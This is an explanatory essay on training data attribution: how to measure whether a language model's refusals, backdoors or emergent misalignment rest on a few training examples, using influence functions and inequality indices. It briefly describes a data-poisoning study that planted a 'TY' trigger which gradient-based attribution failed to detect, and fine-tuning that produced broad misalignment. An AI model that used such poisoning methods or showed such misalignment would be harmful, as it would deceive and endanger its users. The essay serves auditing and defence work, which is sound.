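# Measuring how far a model's safety behavior depends on a few training examples

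## What does it mean for a behavior to rest on a few training examples?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a trained model's behavior. It applies to any machine-learning model, but much recent work concerns large language models. Developers train these in stages, first on a huge body of general text (pretraining) and then on much smaller sets of chosen conversations and ratings (fine-tuning). An attribution method gives each example an attribution score for one behavior. The score is positive if the example pushed the model toward the behavior, negative if it pushed the model away, and zero if it made no difference. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, calls examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

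Suppose a chat model fine-tuned on 100,000 examples refuses to explain how to forge a prescription. An auditor wants to know whether the refusal depends on fifty of those examples or fifty thousand.

Whether a behavior rests on a few examples matters first for filtering. A developer can delete a few examples that cause a bad behavior and retrain, but needs another remedy if half the dataset causes it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* gives an example of successful filtering. During a late round of training, the open model OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. Removing the examples flagged as responsible and retraining reduced the problem significantly.

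Whether a behavior rests on a few examples also matters for security. An attacker who plants a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, usually controls a small part of the data, so a defender hopes that attribution will point to that part. It also matters for judging how fragile a safeguard is, since a refusal that depends on fifty examples could vanish if a routine clean-up script removed them.

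### Three things "concentrated" can mean

The auditor's question is really three questions, and people slide between them easily.

One question is whether a few examples account for most of the total attribution score. We can check this from the scores alone, without retraining.

Another question is whether deleting a small set of examples would end the behavior. In a removal test, a researcher deletes the highest-scoring examples, retrains the model, and checks whether the behavior weakens more than it does after deleting the same number at random. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, state the ideal version of the problem as finding, among all sets of at most *k* examples, the one whose removal changes the chosen quantity the most. The number of sets grows too quickly with *k* to try them all, so in practice researchers rank examples by score and delete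 from the top.

The last question, about retention, is whether a small set of examples produces the behavior on its own. To test this, the researcher trains on only the highest-scoring examples and checks whether the behavior still appears. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the difference between removal and retention in terms of necessary and sufficient sets. Most influence methods look for the most *necessary* examples, whose removal would make the model worse even if all the other data stayed in place. A coreset, which is a small subset chosen to stand in for the full data, is a *sufficient* set.

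A toy case shows how much these can differ. Suppose *m* of the 100,000 examples affect the refusal, they are interchangeable, and the model refuses whenever its training included at least *k* of them. Retaining the refusal requires keeping *k* of these examples. Eliminating it requires removing *m* − *k* + 1, because the model still refuses until fewer than *k* are left. Any attribution method that treats interchangeable examples alike will give all *m* the same score and every other example zero.

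| Relevant examples (*m*) | Number needed (*k*) | Where the score lies | Fewest to remove | Fewest to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 examples, equally | 50 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 examples, equally | 1 | 50 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 50,000 examples, equally | 49,951 | 50 |

With fifty relevant examples, the score is divided among them in the same way whether the model needs only one of them or all fifty. An auditor who sees only the scores therefore cannot tell whether the model would still refuse after losing any 49 of the examples or would stop refusing after losing any one. The case with 50,000 relevant examples should worry a safety team for a different reason, which is that fifty examples would be enough to install the behavior in a new model, even though the score is spread evenly across half the dataset and no realistic filter would remove the behavior.

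Redundancy is a worse problem for the most intuitive score, the leave-one-out score, which is the change in behavior when one example is dropped and the model is retrained. If any one of fifty examples is enough to produce the behavior, dropping one changes nothing because the other 49 remain. All fifty examples therefore score zero, although together they are the whole cause of the behavior.

Real training data is full of this kind of repetition. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how repetition affects attribution. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from, and varied how many differently worded documents stated the same fact. With one document per fact, EK-FAC, a leading influence method explained below, found the right document 70 percent of the time. With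 fifty per fact, only 45 percent of the right documents were in its top fifty. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90 percent to under 10. When no example scores much higher than the rest, it can therefore mean either that many examples contributed or that the method failed to identify the ones that did.

Removal and retention tests can give different results in real models too. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, produced it by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. Deleting the highest-scoring fifth of the data, 1,180 examples, lowered the rate only to about 40 percent, so the behavior looks spread out by the removal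 test. But training on a random 5 percent of the data, 295 examples, was enough to match the full dataset. This matches the toy case with large *m* and small *k*, where many examples can help produce the behavior but only a few of them are needed.

Retention results also depend on how long the training runs. In the same experiments, a single pass over 1 percent of the data caused little misalignment. When the researchers repeated the highest-scoring 1 percent until the model had received as many updates as in the full run, most of the misalignment returned. The number of examples needed can therefore be stated only for a given starting model and amount of training.

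### Turning a behavior into a number

Attribution methods require a behavior such as refusing to be expressed as a behavior function, which takes the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training, written θ) and returns a single number measuring the behavior. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) requires only that this function be differentiable, so that one can calculate how it responds to small changes in the parameters. The investigator is otherwise free to choose the function, and the attribution results depend on that choice.

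For language models the raw material is usually a log-probability. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and adding up the logarithms of these probabilities along an answer gives the log-probability of the whole answer. For a refusal, a natural behavior function is

$$f_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) = \log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid \text{request}) - \log p_\theta(\text{compliance} \mid \text{request}).$$

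The difference is positive when the model assigns a higher probability to the refusal than to the compliant answer. Some training examples make both answers likelier, perhaps just because they mention prescriptions, and subtracting cancels that shared effect. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) similarly takes the score for a correct sentence minus the score for a minimally different wrong one. Since the two sentences differ only in the property under study, this contrast should come closest to isolating it.

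Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, measured refusal in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by the log-probability of the opening words "I can't", without subtracting anything from it. This value was very low even on prompts that the model refused, presumably because the model has many other ways to refuse. In one test set, the cut-off that best separated refused prompts from answered ones was near −28, which corresponds to a probability below one in a trillion. A behavior function built on one fixed phrase directly measures only how likely that phrase is, which is a proxy for refusal.

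For a backdoor, the behavior is a difference between two inputs rather than two outputs:

$$f_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta) = \log p_\theta(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt with trigger}) - \log p_\theta(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt alone}).$$

A model that always produces the target output scores near zero here, as it should, because the output doesn't depend on a trigger and so isn't a backdoor. The subtraction also addresses a practical difficulty. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers poisoned 5 percent of 5,000 ordinary instruction examples by adding the prefix "TY" and changing the sentiment of the response. Gradient-based attribution methods were consistently poor at identifying the poisoned examples because, apart from the trigger and the altered tone, these closely resembled the clean ones.

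Misalignment is harder to pin down, because no single answer defines it. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers from the misaligned model to each of 44 questions and had another language model grade every answer from 0 to 9, with low grades for misaligned ones. They then used the grades as weights. Leaving aside details of scaling, and with the sign chosen so that higher means worse, the function is

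$$f_{\text{misaligned}}(\theta) = \sum_{q}\sum_{j} \left(\bar r_q - r_{qj}\right)\, \log p_\theta(y_{qj} \mid q),$$

where $y_{qj}$ is the *j*-th answer to question *q*, $r_{qj}$ is its grade and $\bar r_q$ is the average grade for that question. Answers worse than average count positively, and answers better than average count negatively. What all ten answers have in common, such as being in English or offering advice, largely cancels. The grades stay fixed while the log-probabilities respond to θ, so the function is differentiable even though the judge's opinion is not.

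### Influence functions

With a behavior function in hand, the obvious way to score an example is to delete it, retrain and measure the change. For 100,000 examples that means 100,000 training runs. Influence functions, which machine-learning researchers took over from robust statistics, replace the retraining with a calculation. Imagine turning up the weight of one training example very slightly. The best-fitting parameters shift a little, and the behavior function shifts with them. The influence is the rate of that shift. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the standard formula, which for one extra copy of example $z_i$ in a dataset of *n* comes to

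$$s_i = -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i, \theta^*).$$

$\theta^*$ stands for the trained parameters and $L(z_i, \theta)$ for the loss on the example, the error that training is designed to reduce. Flipping the sign gives the predicted effect of deleting the example.

The formula is easiest to read from the right, starting with the gradient $\nabla L(z_i, \theta^*)$. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss on this example would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training lowers the loss, so the minus sign reverses the gradient to give the direction in which training on this example would move the parameters.

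The Hessian *H* records curvature, or how quickly the slope of the average training loss changes as the parameters move. One example can barely shift the parameters in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the data strongly constrains them there, whereas a small pull moves them a long way in directions where the loss is almost flat. Multiplying the example's pull by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, shrinks it along the sharply curved directions and stretches it along the flat ones, which gives the predicted shift in the parameters. The score compares this shift with $\nabla f$, the direction that most increases the behavior. It is positive if the shift is along that direction, negative if the shift is against it, and zero if the two are at right angles.

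The sample mean is the simplest case, and every step can be done by hand. Let the "model" be one number θ, fitted to data $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ by minimizing the average of $\tfrac12 (x_i - \theta)^2$. The best fit is the mean, $\bar x$. Let the behavior function be θ itself. Then the gradient of the loss is $\bar x - x_i$, the Hessian is 1, the gradient of the behavior function is 1, and

$$s_i = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{n}.$$

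Each point's influence is its deviation from the mean, divided by the number of points, *n*. For the five values 2, 4, 4, 4 and 11, the mean is 5 and the scores are −0.6, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and +1.2. The formula predicts that deleting the 11 will lower the mean by 1.2, but the mean actually falls by 1.5, to 3.5. The exact calculation divides by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, so the error is large in this example but would be negligible with five million points.

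For large language models, *H* is too big to store or invert, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. The largest model that Grosse and colleagues examined has 52 billion parameters, so its full matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They instead use eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). This method replaces the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvature, and treats each layer as independent of the others, which leaves one block per layer. It approximates each block as the product of two much smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC keeps the principal directions that this product implies but measures the curvature along each of them again from data, which is the "eigenvalue correction". Finally, it adds a small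 constant, called damping, to every curvature so that nearly flat directions do not produce enormous scores.

Many researchers leave out the curvature. Gradient cosine similarity treats *H* as the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in every direction, and scores an example by the angle between its gradient and the gradient of the behavior function. This ignores which directions the rest of the data already constrains, as well as the length of the gradient, so an example with a large gradient scores no higher than one with a small gradient in the same direction.

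These omissions may matter little for ranking examples. Paulo and colleagues found that filtering by cosine similarity worked almost as well as filtering by EK-FAC. But concentration depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and cosine similarity confines every score to between −1 and 1. Sindlinger and colleagues normalize their scores to keep a few examples with huge gradients from dominating. That is sensible for retrieval, but it removes some of the inequality that a concentration measure is supposed to detect. Normalizing can also change the order. When Habibi and colleagues divided by gradient length, the results correlated at −0.80 with the original scores.

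### Datamodels, and why anyone may add scores up

There is a way to score examples without gradients. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained a very large number of image classifiers on random subsets of a dataset and fitted a regression that predicts a model's output from the list of examples it saw. In its linear form, a datamodel for training subset *S* is

$$g(S) = w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i.$$

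The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of example *i*, the amount by which including it raises the predicted output, whatever else is in the subset. Ilyas and colleagues predicted the classifier's margin, which is its raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any wrong class. Any of the behavior functions above could replace the margin.

An influence score describes the effect of slightly changing an example's training weight in a model trained on all the data, while a datamodel weight describes an example's average effect across many partial datasets. Datamodel weights can therefore depend on the size of those subsets, especially when examples are redundant. In the earlier case of fifty interchangeable examples, any one of which is enough for a refusal, suppose the subsets are random halves of the data. Including a given example changes the outcome only if the other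 49 are all missing, which has a chance of roughly one in 560 trillion, so all fifty weights would be practically zero. If the subsets were small enough to contain only one or two of the fifty, the same examples would get substantial weights.

Both methods assume additivity, meaning that the effect of a group is the sum of the effects of its members. A linear datamodel has this assumption built into its equation. For influence functions, Koh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that additivity holds automatically when the quantity of interest is a test prediction or a test loss. Concentration measures depend on additivity because a claim such as "1 percent of examples hold 60 percent of the score" treats the total as something that can be divided among examples. Without additivity, the scores can still be summed, but the sum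 does not correspond to any effect.

Actual retraining is not additive. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) attribute additivity to the linear approximation in influence functions, not to the training process. Additivity fails even for the sample mean. Deleting *k* of *n* points changes the mean by *n*/(*n* − *k*) times the sum of their influence scores, so deleting half the data changes it by twice the predicted amount.

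Near-duplicates break it more severely, and in opposite directions depending on what one does with them. Suppose a developer *adds* two near-identical examples. Each looks valuable alone, but the second contributes almost nothing once the first is in, so the sum overstates the effect. Now suppose the developer *deletes* a cluster of copies. Each deletion looks harmless while the other copies remain, so the sum understates the effect. Hu and colleagues worked out the deletion case exactly for linear regression. If an example has *c* identical copies, each with leverage *h* (a measure of how strongly a point determines the model's own prediction at that point), then deleting all of them has

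$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of deleting one. Additivity would make this ratio *c*. With ten copies and a leverage of 0.09, the ratio is 91.

How much this matters depends on which examples someone removes. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, computed first-order scores very precisely for a 2-billion-parameter language model and used them to predict its test loss after the deletion of random 1 percent subsets of its fine-tuning data. Predictions and results correlated at 0.97, so adding up scores can work well for small, scattered deletions. It works less well for the highest-scoring examples, because they tend to resemble one another. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the usual method of picking the top-ranked examples ignores interactions between them and so selects redundant sets. Heo and colleagues added a correction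 for each pair of examples in a group, and on six combinations of dataset and small model their estimates tracked retraining substantially better than plain sums did. Plain sums are least reliable for groups of top-scoring examples, which are the groups that anyone measuring concentration needs to assess.

### Drawing the distribution

Assuming scores can be added, the standard way to show how their total is divided is the Lorenz curve, which economists use for incomes. It plots the running total of the scores, sorted from lowest to highest. Suppose five training examples have scores of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12, which add up to 20. The lowest-scoring example, 20 percent of the set, has 5 percent of the total score. The lowest two have 10 percent, the lowest three 20 percent, the lowest four 40 percent, and all five 100 percent.

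The curve plots the cumulative fraction of the score against the fraction of examples, joining these points from the bottom-left corner. It rises gradually over the first four fifths of the examples and steeply over the last fifth. If all five scores were equal, it would be a straight diagonal, known as the line of equality. If one example held the entire score, the curve would stay at zero for the first four fifths and then rise to the top-right corner. The further the curve falls below the diagonal, the more unequal the scores. The curve also shows top shares. It reaches 40 percent after four of the five examples, so the top fifth holds the other 60 percent. Summarizing the curve in one number requires further choices about what should count as more concentrated.

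A Lorenz curve shows how unequal the scores are. For the fifty interchangeable examples among 100,000, the curve stays near zero for the first 99.95 percent of examples and then climbs almost vertically. It has that shape whether the refusal needs one of the fifty or all of them, so it doesn't show how many examples must be removed to eliminate the refusal, or how few would be enough to produce it.

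The five scores in the drawing were all positive, but real influence scores include negative ones. In the sample-mean example, the scores were −0.6, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and +1.2, which sum to zero. Influence scores sum to zero for any behavior function at an exact minimum of the average training loss, because the pulls of all the examples balance there. Developers rarely train language models all the way to a minimum, so in practice the scores don't cancel exactly, but their total can still be tiny compared with the individual scores. Dividing by such a total gives meaningless shares, so anyone drawing the curve first has to decide how to handle the negative scores.

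## What rules should a measure of concentration obey?

Many formulas can reduce a Lorenz curve to one number, and they can rank the same two curves differently. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, proposed choosing among such formulas by testing them against general principles. One is that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one should lower measured inequality. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, applied Dalton's principles to signal processing, where engineers call a signal sparse if a few of its components carry most of its energy. They combined four rules from Dalton with two that Rickard and Fallon had proposed in 2004, and tested fifteen measures against all six.

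The same tests apply to attribution if we treat each training example as a person and its score as that person's income. But economists' reasons for accepting a rule are usually about people, so we need to re-examine each rule for training examples. Below, $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_n)$ is the list of scores and $C(s)$ is the index, with higher values meaning more concentrated. At least one score is positive and none are negative, since negative scores raise separate problems.

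### Anonymity and the transfer principle

Anonymity requires that $C(\Pi s) = C(s)$ for every reordering $\Pi$ of the list, so it doesn't matter which example has which score. Hurley and Rickard consider this so basic that they define it but don't test for it, since every measure passes.

Fifty training examples that each score 2 might be fifty unrelated conversations, or one conversation that someone pasted fifty times with small edits. The index is the same in both cases, but an auditor would want to treat the edited copies as one source. The auditor could merge the copies into a single item and add up their scores, but adding scores works worst for near-duplicates.

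Merging training examples can raise or lower a concentration index. Slides on the website of Stata, a statistics-software company, list a rule from the study of industries that a merger of two or more firms must not lower measured concentration, and note that the Gini coefficient breaks it. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 2 have a Gini coefficient of 0.17, but merging the two 1s leaves two equal scores of 2, so the coefficient drops to zero. An auditor therefore has to decide what counts as one example before computing an index.

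The transfer principle says that whenever $s_i > s_j$ and $0 < \delta < (s_i - s_j)/2$,

$$C(\ldots, s_i - \delta, \ldots, s_j + \delta, \ldots) < C(s).$$

The index must fall when some score is moved from a higher-scoring example to a lower-scoring one without reversing their order. For example, it must be lower for the scores 0, 2, 3, 4 than for 0, 1, 3, 5, because moving one unit from the 5 to the 1 turns the second list into the first.

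Dalton used the principle to reject the mean deviation, which is the average distance of incomes from their mean. That measure does not change if the government taxes people just above the mean and gives the money to millionaires, as long as nobody crosses the mean. Top shares have a similar defect, since the share of the top 1 percent stays the same when score moves among the other 99 percent.

Dalton argued for the principle by assuming that an extra pound does more good to a poor person than to a rich one, so a transfer downward raises total welfare. He compared incomes to rainfall across farming districts, where uneven rain matters because it reduces the harvest. For an auditor, the closest counterpart to the harvest is how the model behaves after someone removes or adds examples. The toy case of fifty interchangeable examples showed that the scores do not determine this behavior, so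 the welfare argument does not carry over. The remaining reason to accept the principle is that a transfer downward is what most people mean by spreading a total more evenly.

Because the principle has only that support, it can be relaxed slightly. An auditor has no reason to care about a transfer between the 60,000th and 70,000th examples in the ranking. It might be enough to require that such transfers never *raise* the index, a weaker condition that top shares meet.

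### Scale invariance

Scale invariance requires $C(\lambda s) = C(s)$ for every $\lambda > 0$. Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change $C$, so $C$ depends only on each score's share of the total.

Dalton argued the opposite of this rule. He defined inequality as the welfare attainable under equal incomes divided by the welfare people actually have. If welfare is the logarithm of income, that ratio is the logarithm of the arithmetic mean over the logarithm of the geometric mean. Doubling every income adds log 2 to the top and the bottom, which brings the ratio closer to 1, so on his account a general rise in incomes reduces inequality. He added that the rise has to be genuine, since counting incomes in shillings instead of pounds doesn't reduce inequality.

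Later economists mostly adopted scale invariance anyway. Subramanian (2016), in *Inequality, Poverty, Two Invariance Conditions, and a Product Rule*, describes Kolm's objection from the other side. If two people's incomes rise from 1 and 50 to 2 and 100, the gap between them doubles, but a scale-invariant index doesn't change. Kolm called such indices "rightist" and proposed alternatives that stay constant when everyone gains the same *amount*.

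Dalton's remark about shillings is the best argument for scale invariance in attribution. Changing from natural logarithms to base 2 multiplies every log-probability score by 1.44, and nobody would want that to affect the index. Attribution methods also differ by constant factors unrelated to the data.

A scale-invariant index does not measure the absolute size of the effect. Suppose the scores for a refusal add up to 20 in one model and to 0.02 in another, with identical shares. The fine-tuning data pushed the first model strongly toward refusing and barely affected the second, perhaps because that model already refused after pretraining. The index is the same for both, so the total should be reported with it. Subramanian describes a weaker requirement from Zheng, under which a change of units may alter the index's values but not its ranking of any two distributions. The standard deviation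 meets this requirement and reflects absolute size, but it is only useful for comparing scores in the same units, which rules out most comparisons between attribution methods.

### Replication invariance

Replication invariance requires

$$C(s, s, \ldots, s) = C(s).$$

Under Dalton's principle of proportionate additions to persons, a country's inequality should not change if each inhabitant gains an identical twin. The index then depends on what fraction of people hold what fraction of income, which allows comparisons between countries of different sizes.

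Hurley and Rickard, who call the rule "cloning", defend it by arguing that a good measure should converge as more values are drawn from the same distribution. In their experiment with draws from a Poisson distribution, only three of the fifteen measures converged, and the Gini coefficient was one of them. This argument suits attribution well, because researchers often find it impractical to score a whole pretraining corpus and score a sample instead. It assumes that the sample includes the rare examples with very high scores.

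Copying a dataset, however, affects the total differently from copying a population. Each twin in the copied country has a full income, so total income doubles. When a developer copies every training example, the average loss and its minimum stay the same. The influence-function formula divides by *n*, which has doubled, so each copy gets half the original score and the total does not change. Because the index is scale-invariant, halving every score does not affect it. For influence functions at an exact minimum, the rule therefore works as economists intended, although here it also relies on scale invariance.

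The rule for copied datasets breaks down with leave-one-out scores, which are zero for redundant examples. If a refusal depends on a single example, that example has the entire score, so concentration is at its maximum. Once the developer copies the dataset, every score is zero and the index is undefined. Copying also changes the training run by doubling the number of updates, unless the developer halves the number of passes.

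### Rules that follow from the core

Hurley and Rickard's other three tests follow from the rules above. Each is still worth stating because the tests are easier to judge than the rules.

One concerns adding the same amount to every score. For any $\alpha > 0$, if the scores are not all equal,

$$C(s_1 + \alpha, \ldots, s_n + \alpha) < C(s).$$

Dalton noticed that this rule follows from scale invariance and the transfer principle. Suppose every income rises by the same proportion. By scale invariance, this leaves inequality unchanged. If the increase is then redistributed so that everyone gets an equal amount, income moves from richer to poorer, and by the transfer principle inequality falls.

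One entry in Hurley and Rickard's table of results contradicts this. It lists the square root of the sum of squares, divided by the sum, as passing both of those rules but failing equal additions. The measure actually passes equal additions. For scores of 1, 3 and 5, the ratio is 0.657, and adding 0.5 to each score lowers it to 0.637.

In attribution, equal additions can arise when the behavior function does not subtract the log-probability of compliance, because every example in fluent English may then raise the function by a similar amount. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 might become 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, which lowers the top example's share from 100 percent to 60. The rule correctly ranks the second list as more even, but the difference comes from the model learning English. A low index is therefore a reason to check how the auditor defined the behavior.

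Another consequence concerns one score that grows without limit, a rule that Hurley and Rickard name after Bill Gates. Formally, for every example *i* there is some $\beta_i > 0$ such that for all $\alpha > 0$,

$$C(\ldots, s_i + \beta_i + \alpha, \ldots) > C(\ldots, s_i + \beta_i, \ldots).$$

Once one example's score is large enough, making it larger must raise the index. They prove it from the transfer principle and scale invariance, and a list of three scores is enough to follow the proof:

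1. Start with scores of 2, 4 and 6. Take half of each of the smaller scores and give it to the largest, which leaves 1, 2 and 9. These transfers run from lower to higher, the reverse of what the transfer principle describes, so the index rises.
2. Double everything, to get 2, 4 and 18. By scale invariance, the index does not change.
3. Compare the result with the start. The smaller scores are back where they were, the largest has grown from 6 to 18, and the index is higher.

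Changing the fraction in the first step can produce any larger top score. If the growing example does not start as the largest, we set $\beta_i$ to a value that makes it the largest.

The proof fails when only one example has a positive score, because the others have nothing to take. The rule itself also fails there, as Subramanian's two-person case shows. Going from (0, 1) to (0, 100) multiplies every score by 100, so a scale-invariant index cannot change. This is the right result for shares, because the same example holds the entire total before and after.

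Hurley and Rickard's last rule concerns zeros. They call it "babies", after newcomers with no wealth:

$$C(s_1, \ldots, s_n, 0) > C(s_1, \ldots, s_n).$$

Adding an example that scores zero must raise the index. The proof needs replication invariance as well as the transfer principle and scale invariance. Here it is for two scores, 2 and 4:

1. Make three copies: 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4. By replication invariance, the index does not change.
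2. Empty the last copy into the other two. Its 2 is split between the other 2s, and its 4 between the other 4s, which gives 3, 6, 3, 6, 0, 0. Score has moved away from examples that were no better off than the recipients, so the index rises.
3. Multiply everything by two thirds, to get 2, 4, 2, 4, 0, 0. By scale invariance, the index does not change.
4. Rearrange this as two copies of 2, 4, 0. By replication invariance again, the index is the same as for 2, 4, 0 alone.

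So the list 2, 4, 0 must have a higher index than the list 2, 4. The same argument works for a list of *n* scores, with *n* + 1 copies.

### The problem of irrelevant data

This conclusion is fairly natural for incomes, since a newcomer with no money is poor, but it is awkward for training data. An example that scores zero has nothing to do with the behavior, so an auditor might reasonably want an index that stays the same when someone adds irrelevant data to the corpus. Hurley and Rickard's proof means that no index can do that while also obeying the transfer principle, scale invariance and replication invariance.

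Adding irrelevant training examples can raise the Gini coefficient substantially. Suppose a refusal depends equally on 50,000 of 100,000 examples, and the developer adds 900,000 cooking recipes that do not affect it. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.95, but the number of examples needed to produce the refusal and the number that must be deleted to end it stay the same.

Economists who study industries faced the same choice and gave up replication invariance. By concentration they usually mean the extent to which a small number of firms account for most of an industry's output, as Rosenbluth puts it in *Measures of Concentration*. A registered company that sells nothing should not affect concentration in this sense. *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity* (Kvålseth, 2022) therefore lists indifference to zeros among the properties a market index must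 have.

The best-known index of this kind is the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. Its reciprocal is the effective number. A small comparison shows the drawbacks of each choice.

| Scores | Gini coefficient | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 2, 4, 2, 4 (copied) | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 2, 4, 0 (irrelevant example added) | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Copying the list halves the Herfindahl index and so doubles the effective number. Hall and Tideman made it a rule that splitting every share into *k* equal parts should divide the index by *k*. Kvålseth dismisses their rule as unrealistic for markets, where nobody splits every firm into equal pieces at once. But developers do repeat whole datasets, and the rule then means that the model's safety behavior depends on twice as many examples.

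### The economists' own dispute

Even some income researchers criticize replication invariance. Shorrocks described it as "perhaps the least controversial" of the secondary properties of an inequality index. Subramanian (2010) quotes that remark to dispute it in *Variable Populations and Inequality-Sensitive Ethical Judgments*.

Subramanian starts from a society in which one person owns everything. If a penniless person joins, Subramanian contends, inequality should not rise, because it was already as bad as it could be. If a second person joins who is just as rich as the owner, inequality should fall. Both judgments sound reasonable, but together they conflict with replication invariance. Replication invariance makes two rich and two poor people exactly as unequal as one rich and one poor. Removing one of the rich must then raise inequality, since adding that person back would lower it.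 But this leaves one rich person and two poor, which is the one rich and one poor person plus a penniless newcomer, so inequality should not have risen. The squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean, then squared) can rise a lot as penniless people join, from 99 when one person in a hundred owns everything to 199 when one in two hundred does.

A more recent exchange concerns two versions of the Gini coefficient. One averages the income differences over all pairs of people, including each person paired with themselves, and the other leaves out the self-pairs. When one of two people has all the income, the first version equals 0.5 and the second equals 1. Only the first obeys replication invariance.

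Sethi (2023), in *Notes on the Gini Coefficient*, defends teaching both versions of the coefficient. Sethi argues that merging two identical populations can create a different kind of society. One owner among two people has no peers, while a thousand owners among two thousand people have to accommodate one another, and the rights they work out among themselves may eventually spread. Ray (2023), in *Notes on “Notes on the Gini Coefficient”*, replies that the second version leads to absurdities. It rates one owner among two people as unequal as one owner among a million, and more unequal than two owners among a million. Ray also uses an example from Foster to show that, without a rule linking populations of different sizes, the other rules would allow using the Gini coefficient for even-sized populations and the coefficient of variation for odd-sized ones.

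With 100,000 examples, the two versions of the Gini differ by one part in 100,000, so the choice of formula hardly matters, but the disagreement behind it does. Sethi's point is arguably stronger for data than for people, because copied examples stand in for each other, and a behavior that survives the loss of one copy is sturdier than one that doesn't. The results Ray calls absurd are absurd only if we care about the fraction of examples responsible for a behavior. An auditor may instead want to know how many examples to inspect. If one example is responsible, the answer is one whether the corpus holds two examples or a million, so it isn't absurd for an index to treat those cases alike.

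Subramanian describes the conflict as one of "fractions versus whole numbers", and how to resolve it depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the auditor is comparing two behaviors of one model on one corpus, *n* is fixed and the conflict does not arise. When corpora differ in size, a fraction-based index such as the Gini is interpretable only if the auditor states what went into each corpus. Otherwise a developer could make any behavior look concentrated by padding the data.

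### The rules allow many indices

Hurley and Rickard's best-known finding is that, of their fifteen measures, only the Gini coefficient passed all six tests. At least one index outside those fifteen can also pass them, though readers can easily take the finding to mean that none can.

Hurley and Rickard's list left out two standard measures from economics, the squared coefficient of variation and the Theil index, which is based on entropy. Dalton showed in 1920 that the coefficient of variation responds to every transfer, stays constant under scaling and replication, and falls when the same amount is added to every score. The squared version keeps these properties. Hurley and Rickard's two theorems then show that it passes the remaining tests, except when only one score is positive, a case no scale-invariant index can pass. The same reasoning applies to the Theil index. Ray names the Theil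 index and the coefficient of variation as alternatives to the Gini that satisfy the core rules.

Machine-learning researchers have since added others. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, needed a measure of how unevenly a network's weights are distributed, to help decide how many to delete. They proposed the PQ Index, which compares two ways of averaging the weights, and proved that it passes all six tests. They also acknowledge that Hurley and Rickard had given a proof for a similar form. In its simplest version the index equals

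$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \mathrm{CV}^2}},$$

where CV is the coefficient of variation, so it always ranks distributions in the same order as the older measure. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) puts the PQ Index and the Gini side by side as passing every test. By contrast, the largest difference between any two values passes only replication invariance and the giant-score rule.

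The core rules therefore pick out a class of indices, and something else has to decide among its members.

### When the choice makes no difference

Sometimes every index in the class ranks two sets of scores the same way. Economists say that scores *s* Lorenz-dominate scores *t* if the Lorenz curve for *s* is never below the curve for *t* and is above it somewhere. By the Lorenz dominance theorem, this happens exactly when $C(s) < C(t)$ for every index $C$ that obeys anonymity, the transfer principle, scale invariance and replication invariance. If the curves cross, at least two of these indices rank *s* and *t* differently.

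The proof uses each rule once. If *s* has *n* scores and *t* has *m*, copying *s* *m* times and *t* *n* times gives lists of equal length, which can then be scaled to the same total. By a classical theorem about ordered lists, if one curve lies nowhere below the other, a finite series of downward transfers and reorderings turns the more unequal list into the more equal one. Each transfer lowers the index. If the curves cross, one can build an index that responds mainly to the part of the distribution where *s* is more equal, and another that responds mainly to the part where *t* is.

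Aaberge et al. (2017), in a tribute to the economist Tony Atkinson, credit his 1970 paper with connecting inequality rankings to the comparison of Lorenz curves, and note that Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier. Like Dalton, Atkinson approached the problem through welfare. He showed that people who agree on little beyond the transfer principle can sometimes still agree on which of two distributions is more unequal (LIS, 2017).

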